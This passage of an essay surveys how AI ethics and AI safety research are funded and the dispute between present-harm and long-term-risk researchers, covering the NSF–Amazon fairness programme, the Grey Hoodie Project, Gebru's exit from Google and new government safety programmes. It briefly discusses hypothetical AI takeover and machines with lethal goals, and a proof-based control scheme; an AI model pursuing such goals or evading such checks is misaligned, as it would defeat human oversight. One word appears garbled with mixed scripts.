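The evaluation is better evidence of what grantees did than of what the money caused. The ACLU, for example, might have won some of those bans without the grant. The evaluation rests largely on grantees' own reports and on 30 interviews, and only eight of the 37 grantees who received the survey answered it. The evaluators also had to reconstruct the Initiative's theory of how its grants would lead to change, because nobody had written one down at the start. The count of ten may be too low, because companies seldom tell academics that they have acted on their advice, and confidentiality agreements kept some grantees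 from discussing such cases.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon set up a three-year programme called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. Each committed $10 million. The first call offered $7.6 million, in awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million for projects of up to three years.

Under the terms of the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019), Amazon had no say in which proposals won funding. Applicants sent NSF a single budget without knowing how the two funders would divide it. NSF ran the review, which Amazon could not join or observe. Amazon could not read the proposals and received only aggregate figures, such as how many had come in and how reviewers had rated them. Once NSF had picked the winners, it gave Amazon their names and budgets, and Amazon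 paid its share through a separate contract or gift. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the academics agreed.

Critics thought these rules did not cover enough. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington said that Amazon was "piggybacking" on NSF's peer review, and that researchers who refused Amazon's money on principle might stay away from the one federal programme designed for their subject. Sarah Roberts of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows* reports both objections. It also reports that Amazon received a free licence to use inventions from the projects, on the same terms as the federal government, and that one of the grantees' two annual meetings would be at Amazon's Seattle offices.

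Amazon was also disputing a study at the time by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, which had found that Amazon's face-analysis product was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and darker-skinned people. Amazon criticised their method and said they had not tested its latest version. That April, a group of researchers including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio publicly defended the study.

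The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler objected to this funding model in *Nature*, arguing that research on whether AI is fair must have public funding and that governments should make companies share data with researchers who do not depend on them. NSF replied that partnerships give university researchers real-world problems to work on, and that this one would produce open tools, data and papers. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) gives both sides. Benkler was a co-director of the Berkman Klein Center, which received $8.3 million from the Initiative. That money was not public either, although a donor's personal fortune differs from funding by a company whose product is under scrutiny.

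NSF had the stronger argument about selection. Weber's worry that Amazon would learn who had applied, for instance, does not fit the published terms. NSF's answer is weaker on the choice of subject. The call asked for computational research led by someone with expertise in computer science, and its stated goal was AI systems that people would "readily" accept. A sociologist who wanted to ask whether the police should use face recognition at all would have struggled to fit that description. According to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, the programme grew out of a conversation between NSF and Amazon. That does not show who wanted the technical emphasis, and NSF's computer science directorate might well have chosen it alone.

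The programme funded 21 projects in its first two years. One asked members of the public what fairness should mean for software that advises judges on bail. Such a tool can be equally accurate for two racial groups, misjudging 20 of every 100 defendants in each, but make different kinds of mistakes. In one group, most of the mistakes may keep harmless people in jail, while in the other most may free people who go on to offend. Respondents slightly preferred a tool that jailed people unnecessarily at the same rate in both groups over one that was equally accurate for both. COMPAS, a heavily criticised risk-scoring tool, is about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but errs towards unnecessary jailing more often with Black defendants.

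Another project tested whether ordinary users could audit an online system together by pooling records of how it had treated each of them. A single user cannot tell whether the system discriminates, because they see only their own results.

Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* describes these projects and reports that none of the grantees contacted had concerns about selection. All of them had won funding, so they would not have included anyone who chose not to apply because of Amazon's involvement. Brookings discloses that both NSF and Amazon are its donors.

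NSF's half of the programme cost about $3.3 million a year, or less than half a per cent of the $868 million it requested for AI in 2021. The grant budgets in NSF's database leave out Amazon's share, according to the National Science Foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so adding them up gives too low a total. NSF planned to move the work into its general computer science funding after the third year, which would leave fairness without a clear budget line of its own. It had no such line when the government began cancelling grants in 2025.

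### Ethics institutes at Munich and Oxford

Two gifts to universities in 2019 drew similar criticism. Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence under Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics. Facebook and the university said the research would be independent. Benkler cited the institute in *Nature* as an example of industry trying to shape the debate.

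Facebook was then trying to repair its reputation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. A permanent endowment providing $1.5 million a year would have required $37.5 million, at a payout of 4 per cent. Facebook instead gave five years of support, which costs much less but means that the institute must find new money at the end. Facebook is the obvious place to ask, and the staff can be aware of this even if nobody at the company interferes.

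Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million in June 2019, more than twice James Martin's record gift of the 2000s. Most of it was for a new humanities building, which would also house an Institute for Ethics in AI. Critics at Oxford and elsewhere objected mainly to how Blackstone had made its money, particularly in housing, and said less about AI. Schwarzman did not run an AI company, but Blackstone has since become a large owner of data centres and so has a stake in the AI industry's growth.

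The new institute belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, as FHI did. In 2020, the year the faculty stopped FHI from hiring, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas became the institute's first director, with a professorship in the faculty. The faculty was evidently willing to house externally funded AI research.

Donors with less at stake gave smaller amounts. In 2021 the Kavli Foundation, which supports basic science, committed $1.5 million to each of two centres on the ethics of science, at Berkeley and Cambridge, with AI as one of their priorities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023).

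### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure company funding. It compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades paying for research that would cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry effort to recruit friendly scientists.

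They looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They used CVs and personal websites to record whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. A broader second count also included company money during a doctorate or postdoctoral post and any past job, consultancy or internship. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if the professors had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

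| Group | Grant or award from a company | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All professors whose funding was known | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| AI ethics professors whose funding was known | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The 97 per cent figure counts a summer internship years ago the same as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla would count too, because he had interned at Google, as the paper discloses. The 58 per cent figure is more useful, although it leaves out 16 ethics professors whose funding the brothers could not establish. The true share would be 39 per cent if none of the 16 had taken company money and 71 per cent if all had.

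Of all 83 AI professors whose funding was known, 48 had received company money. That is 58 per cent, the same share as among the ethics researchers, which weakens the charge that companies were targeting their critics. The simplest explanation is that companies paid for AI research in general and that ethics researchers in computer science departments received some of that money.

The study also covers only four elite departments, so we can learn little from it about ordinary universities, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. It counts someone as an ethics researcher on the basis of a single paper, which is a low bar. It leaves out the lawyers, sociologists and philosophers who do much of the work on present harms and who may depend less on companies. The data also contain at least one error, since the school-by-school figures for AI professors with any financial tie add up to 61, while the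 total is given as 75.

More importantly, the study measures professors' contact with company money, not the money's effect. It does not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot show any intent to manipulate. They argue that company money can influence research without it, because professors who need grants will tend to propose what a company is likely to fund, and because people absorb the views of those they work with. This argument is plausible, and research on medicine and tobacco supports it, but it is hard to test because the main effect would be on projects that nobody proposed.

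They also found that Google sponsored FAccT in each of the three years they checked, and that Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two. All but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance, whose organisers included four heads of AI at big banks.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice together with charities and universities. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed how the companies behaved.

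Abdalla and Abdalla recommend that every researcher publish their full funding history, which would cost very little and would have filled the largest gap in the pair's own data. They also recommend that universities consider moving AI ethics out of computer science departments, so that companies can keep funding technical work without also funding the study of its effects.

### Gebru's departure from Google and the founding of DAIR

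The most famous dispute over company influence involved Google's own staff. Gebru had moved there from Microsoft and co-led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudice in their training text, and readers mistaking fluent output for understanding.

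Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She asked them to explain how they had reached that decision and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the authors had submitted the paper too late for internal review and had ignored relevant research. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a protest letter. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. Soon afterwards FAccT, which had accepted the paper, suspended Google as a sponsor.

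Even if Dean was right about the paper's faults, it had passed the conference's peer review, and the managers who tried to stop it worked for a company with a large commercial interest in language models. Other evidence suggests that the problem went beyond this one bad decision. Abdalla and Abdalla cite internal documents, obtained by Reuters that month, in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain topics. Academics who receive company gifts do not have to clear their drafts this way.

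A year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study how AI harms marginalised groups, free from what it called "Big Tech's pervasive influence". The institute raised an initial $3.7 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the money came from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns and does research, raised at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, the Sloan Foundation and Mozilla.

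Both women had a strong record to show these funders. The Chronicle credits their research with persuading Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from face recognition in 2020. The protests after the police killing of George Floyd that spring probably also mattered, but the companies would have faced less criticism without the error rates their research had found.

The Chronicle found that foundations without technology money tended to focus on AI's dangers, while donors who had made their fortunes in technology were more likely to fund its beneficial uses. Omidyar's network did some of each, supporting non-profits that used AI for science and others that defended privacy or pressed for regulation.

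DAIR had five funders and so avoided the dependence on one donor that was common in long-term safety. But together they gave it less than the $5.5 million with which Open Philanthropy had launched Russell's centre at Berkeley in 2016.

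## The argument over attention, from 2018 to the present

Critics of long-term safety research often call it a distraction from the harm AI already does. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, calling worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". For some years this was mostly a disagreement among academics, several of whom proposed ways to end it. It became a public quarrel in 2022 and 2023, when FTX collapsed, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the heads of AI companies began to warn of extinction.

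### The distraction argument

In an essay for *Wired* in November 2022, Gebru objected that technology billionaires, through effective altruism, were funding a kind of "AI safety" that helped companies build ever larger models, which she considered harmful in themselves. FTX had gone bankrupt that month, and Fortune (2022) reported that the scandal had brought effective altruism a lot of negative attention.

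The next dispute was over a March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had run the 2015 grant round. The letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on language models over which Gebru had left Google. The paper's authors were displeased. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

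Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including one they had proposed themselves, to mark synthetic media so that people can recognise it. They rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds". They thought it drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media that repeats old prejudices, and concentrating power. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the many people who may live in the far future should be a main moral priority.

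They also objected to any description of AI as something that acts by itself, because it lets the builders escape responsibility. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products produce. They wanted gig workers, migrants and others whom AI affects to have a say themselves, and argued that academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" could not speak for them.

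A one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" followed two months later. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signers included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others. The critics found this suspicious because some of the people warning about the technology were also selling it.

Put together from these texts, the argument runs roughly like this:

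1. AI systems already do serious harm, mostly to people with little power.
2. Attention, money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to one of AI's dangers is not available for another.
3. Talk of extinction attracts a large share of all three, although the danger is speculative.
4. Such talk also suits AI companies, because it makes their products seem powerful and shifts responsibility from the builder to the machine.
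5. Therefore talk of extinction leaves people less protected from AI than they would otherwise be.

The point about companies explains why the pattern might last, but the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone being insincere, including the executives who signed the statement.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and asked why anyone wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. They trace the ambition to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym that starts with transhumanism and ends with longtermism, and trace those beliefs to Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper. Ozy Brennan doubts that the label explains anything (*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*). The genealogy is the weaker half of the paper, because an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true.

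The better half of Gebru and Torres's argument is about engineering. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. For example, a hospital can test a program that reads X-rays on a set of X-rays, but nobody can put together an equivalent set of tests for a system meant to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems with a clear scope, as Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). Many long-term safety researchers also think that nobody can yet show such an undefined system to be safe, but they conclude that someone should work on the problem, since companies are building these systems anyway.

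### The case for long-term research

The main reply is that the stakes are larger, the argument that persuaded Karnofsky in 2016. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* answers them with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive means about eight million expected deaths. The critics' best answer is that the one in a thousand is a guess, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru measured the error rates they reported.

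Long-term researchers also say that their field is the smaller of the two and so more neglected. This was plainly true in 2014 but is less clear now. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. But they defined safety broadly, and someone who counts only research on controlling very capable systems can still call the field small.

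Another reply is that worry about AI is not a fixed quantity. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person who starts to worry about one danger of AI is more likely to worry about the others. If so, each community also builds support for the other when it draws attention to its own concerns.

The opposite complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", is that research on present harms often ends in a critique of a whole social system, which an engineer cannot do much with. For example, a team that has to halve the gap in a hiring model's error rates between men and women knows what to change, but a team that has to make the model "just" does not.

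The критicism that bias research gives engineers nothing to build is fair to some of the literature but not to all of it. "Gender Shades" gave companies a number that engineers could work on, and Amazon built the Oxford Internet Institute's bias test into a product. The demand to disclose training data is also specific. Sometimes critics conclude that the police should not use face recognition at all, and in those cases they deliberately offer nothing to build. Early long-term research had the same problem, since few engineers in 2014 could have used MIRI's mathematics.

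### The peace proposals

Several academics tried to stop the quarrel before it became public. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He asked them to focus instead on the division he thought mattered, between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. This would put most presentists and futurists on the same side.

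In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked each side to use the other's work. They argued that long-termists should look at current problems because today's policies and collaborations could shape what happens much later. For instance, a rule on testing hiring software might become the model for testing far more capable systems. People working on current problems could use the long-termists' forecasts and contingency plans.

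Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted to drop the two labels, or at least make people say what they meant by them. They found four different questions mixed up in the labels:

- How advanced are the AI systems in question?
- How far in the future are the effects?
- How certain are the effects?
- How extreme are the effects?

A problem can be near-term by the first question and long-term by the second. For example, discrimination by today's software could cause inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers neglected such problems because neither camp regarded them as its own.

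The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can obscure what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that Nick Bostrom was wrong to call it a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, which the survey did not address.

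Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to specify which kind of "long-term" they mean, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and find out why other people have different ones. This would clear up misunderstandings but would not resolve all of the disagreement. For example, a person who thinks we should help the worst-off first will not change their priorities because someone has defined "long-term" more carefully.

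Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accepted this and proposed that the two sides cooperate without settling it. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is their example of what such agreements can achieve. For AI they suggested four subjects:

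- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- limits on surveillance and manipulation

On the last of these, two people could vote for the same bill for different reasons, one because of what companies do with personal data now, and the other because a future government might use AI to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas supported the idea with two historical examples. Physicists and social scientists who agreed on specific policy goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in 2003 that left outsiders with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas feared that politicians would treat a divided AI community as a set of interest groups.

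They acknowledged that such an agreement has drawbacks. It may break as soon as circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if it is vague ("developers should ensure responsible AI development"), the two sides will have stopped arguing without gaining anything.

The pause letter was close to a test of whether the two sides could agree on recommendations without agreeing on the reasons for them, and it went badly. Gebru and colleagues shared several of the letter's recommendations but rejected the letter because of its reasons. They might have accepted an agreement that left the reasons out, but the Future of Life Institute had put its own in the letter.

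The offers of a truce came mostly from the long-term side, which probably did not help. Baum, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Prunkl and Maas all worked at institutes that study global catastrophe, and Cave and Whittlestone worked at the Leverhulme Centre, which covers both subjects. Critics who believe the other side already has the money and the headlines have less to gain from a truce.

### Experiments on public attention

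For years people argued, with hardly any data, over whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

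Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in *New York Times* style so that the writing would be similar across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

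If the distraction argument holds for the public, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some would have looked true by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this. An adjusted p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

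| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
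| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines did make people more worried about existential harm, so participants were evidently reading them. Of the seven results for immediate harm, only the drop of 0.42 in the second study suggests distraction, and it just misses the significance threshold. The drop did not appear again in the third study, which was larger. Judging by the p-value, that study's data would be hard to reconcile with a real drop of more than about 0.2 points. The two studies differed, though. Half of the second sample was British, and its participants rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

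People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The LessWrong post welcomes the result but criticizes Hoes for announcing it with a remark about "sci-fi doom". The remark makes the study a little more credible, since it suggests she wasn't trying to please the people her findings helped.

The experiments provide less evidence about the rest of the distraction argument. Participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. The participants were also members of the public who answered just after reading five headlines, not programme officers or ministers who had been hearing from lobbyists for a year. And by 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news stories about extinction, so the baseline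 would include any distraction that had already happened. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The public may be hard to distract in this way for another reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the subject to their own lives. People worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health. This suggests that those who want strict AI laws because they fear extinction could engage the public better by talking about present harms.

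Some politicians listened to the extinction warning. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that it came up in a speech to the European Parliament, and that Bengio later became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. In Britain, however, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also objects that the dispute neglects poorer countries, where misinformation was already doing damage before chatbots arrived.

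### Where the argument is weakest

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the distraction argument philosophically in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Prunkl is another of the seven authors. In their version of the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. They ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

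They think the main problem is causation. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. Executives in other industries also have plenty of influence on policy, and those at tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down dangers. It would be oddly risky for a company to try to avoid regulation by frightening politicians, because fear tends to make them regulate.

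These are good objections, but they mostly show that the critics have not proved their case. Some of the evidence for the objections is also thin or out of date. For example, Swoboda and colleagues cite Californian laws on deepfakes and President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that politicians still cared about present harms, but Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025.

The argument depends most on the premise that attention and money are limited, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this need not be so, and the history of the two fields' donors suggests they are right about private money. Open Philanthropy chose its causes by tests that ranked present harms low. If it had never taken up AI, it would more likely have spent the money on pandemics than on biased hiring software. Establishing whether money was in fact diverted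 would require grant records.

The premise is much stronger where a single body has to choose. A summit has one agenda, and Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues find this natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit would put warming ahead of local air pollution. Even if that is a good reason, the organisers still put one concern ahead of others. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that research could involve some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want to clean up the training data, which someone worried about loss of control may think achieves little.

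They examine a related argument that I think many critics would prefer if they had to pick. The argument is that AI endangers humanity only through ordinary human failings such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation, so we can deal with the danger by correcting those failings, without separate research on machines taking over.

 

Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to correct human failings is true but useless.

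On the remaining claim, that the danger is speculative, the two sides are arguing about AI itself. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines two publications from the same year that predicted disaster, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both predictions depend on AI improving itself, then becoming superintelligent, then turning out to have lethal goals. Evidence can count for or against each of these steps, unlike in the dispute over who is distracting whom. If the two communities agreed on the probability of such a disaster, they would have much less reason to argue about attention.

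### Who has moved

A few prominent people have changed their minds, mostly towards taking catastrophe seriously. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and switch off the computers. By 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking more of malicious users than of rogue machines. Bengio has supported both causes. He defended Raji and Buolamwini's audit against Amazon's criticism in 2019 and signed the pause letter in 2023.

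Some effective altruists have been friendly toward researchers on AI bias and harm. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the movement's forum, calls Gebru's and Mitchell's dismissals from Google unfair and recommends supporting both as much as possible, though it also quotes Gebru criticizing "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

Mitchell still holds her position but now argues for it differently. With Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), she argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose well-founded goals. A long-term safety researcher could agree with this without giving up any belief about extinction.

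Most researchers stay out of the quarrel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,536 papers from both fields on how far they engaged with the other side. The model classed 32 as openly confrontational, more of them from ethics than from safety, 59 as serious attempts to connect the two fields, and about 95 per cent as "disengagement". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong, since a paper on medical imaging may leave out extinction simply because it isn't relevant. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) locates much of the fighting on social media, at conferences and in public bets between researchers, and attributes it only partly to competition for money.

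The newest version of the critique is about definitions. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro asked where research on race falls under the meaning of "safety" that the leading AI companies use. They concede that it falls under ethics partly because of their own rules. They are concerned that the companies' definition now determines what counts as safety, although it is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers malfunctions and systemic risks. A government that adopted the narrow definition for a new safety programme could leave out research on racism without deciding to cut it.

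## Government money since 2023: new safety programmes and cancelled bias grants

Governments paid for very little research on controlling advanced AI before 2023. Since then Britain has become one of the largest funders of this research, and the American defence research agency, DARPA, has started a programme. Research on AI's present harms also gained public money in Britain and the European Union. It lost some in the United States in the spring of 2025, when NSF cancelled more than 1,700 grants, most of them on other subjects.

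| Programme | Budget | Who can apply | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million | US universities and non-profits | Evidence that machine-learning systems are safe |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | Over £27 million | Researchers in most countries | Alignment and control of advanced AI |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Universities, companies and other groups | Mathematical safety guarantees |
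| Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme | C$27 million | Mainly researchers in Canada | Both long-term safety and present harms |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million | UK research organisations | Harms in policing, health and other services |
| BRAID (UK) | £15.9 million | UK researchers, mainly in the arts and humanities | Ethics and social effects of AI |
| AI Forge (US) | Up to $1.5 million per project at first | US universities and military academies | Interpretability, control and robustness for national security |

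### New public money for long-term safety

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, with Open Philanthropy paying part of the $20 million. NSF reviewed the proposals and made its first awards, totalling $10.9 million, late that year. Applicants had to state what "safe" meant for their system and how they would check it. NSF excluded work that would make a system safer only as a by-product of making it better at its job. Improving a self-driving car's vision would not be enough to qualify, but making the car slow down when it detects an unfamiliar scene might be. Such a rule also makes it harder for researchers to relabel existing work as safety research, a possibility that had worried Open Philanthropy's staff after the 2015 grant round.

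Open Philanthropy, like Amazon in the Fairness in AI programme, was helping to pay for a public funding call on a subject it cared about. It had no product under study, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it had firm views about which of AI's dangers mattered.

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test companies' models before and after release. Its first grant scheme, for "systemic" safety, offered teams led from Britain up to £200,000 each to study how society could withstand AI's effects, including deepfakes and failures in healthcare or banking. Much of that would count as present-harms research under most definitions. A later £5 million Challenge Fund, also with grants of up to £200,000, paid for work on safeguards, control and alignment, which is closer to long-term safety.

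The institute's largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and has since grown to more than £27 million. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get access to computing resources. The institute wanted people from outside machine learning, such as complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists, to work on alignment, and it accepts applications from abroad.

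The Canadian institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business helped fund the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Grant winners deal with a government institute and don't have to please any one company. But the companies are paying for research on a problem they openly want solved, and a sociologist who wanted to find out whether OpenAI's products treat Black users worse would have to find funding elsewhere.

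Safeguarded AI is a larger programme built around a single idea. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled on DARPA. ARIA lets each programme director pick a goal and choose the teams. David Dalrymple, the director of Safeguarded AI, wanted AI systems that come with a proof of safety. Suppose an AI proposes how to balance an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI must then submit its plan with a proof that the plan causes none of them. A much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody needs to trust or understand the AI.

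The weak point is the model of the grid. If the engineers left something out of it, a blackout can still happen even if the proof is correct. This is probably manageable for a power network, because engineers know its physics well. It is much harder to see how anyone would write the model for an AI that negotiates contracts or advises ministers.

Canada announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that has long supported AI, runs the institute's C$27 million research programme and selects the projects. Two of the programme's research networks receive C$700,000 each over two years. One studies fake evidence in court, and the other studies AI systems that handle some dialects worse than others, which is bias research funded by a safety institute.

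### Public money for present harms in Britain and Europe

Responsible AI UK began in 2023 under Gopal Ramchurn, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. It received £31 million from the government's research funding body and passes much of that on through open calls for proposals. Its three largest projects received more than £3 million each. One studies police and courts that rely on uncertain predictions, another studies the limits of language models in medicine and law, and the third builds tools that let people without technical training audit an AI system for harm. An NSF grantee had worked on similar user audits under the Fairness in AI programme.

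The philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who studies how people use technology, run BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) from the University of Edinburgh. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council is paying £15.9 million for it over six years. The name refers to divides between the humanities and the people who build AI, which have little to do with the dispute over extinction risk. BRAID funds fellowships in which academics work with an outside organisation on a problem that organisation faces.

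The European Union's closest equivalent is a call for proposals on gender, race and other biases in AI under Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Projects began in late 2022. They include FINDHR, which works on discrimination in hiring software, and MAMMOth, which works on systems biased against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Horizon Europe normally requires at least three organisations from three countries to apply together, and independent experts score the proposals. The three-country rule leads to large consortia and a lot of administration, but it also makes it hard for any single government to stop a project halfway.

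### The American cancellations

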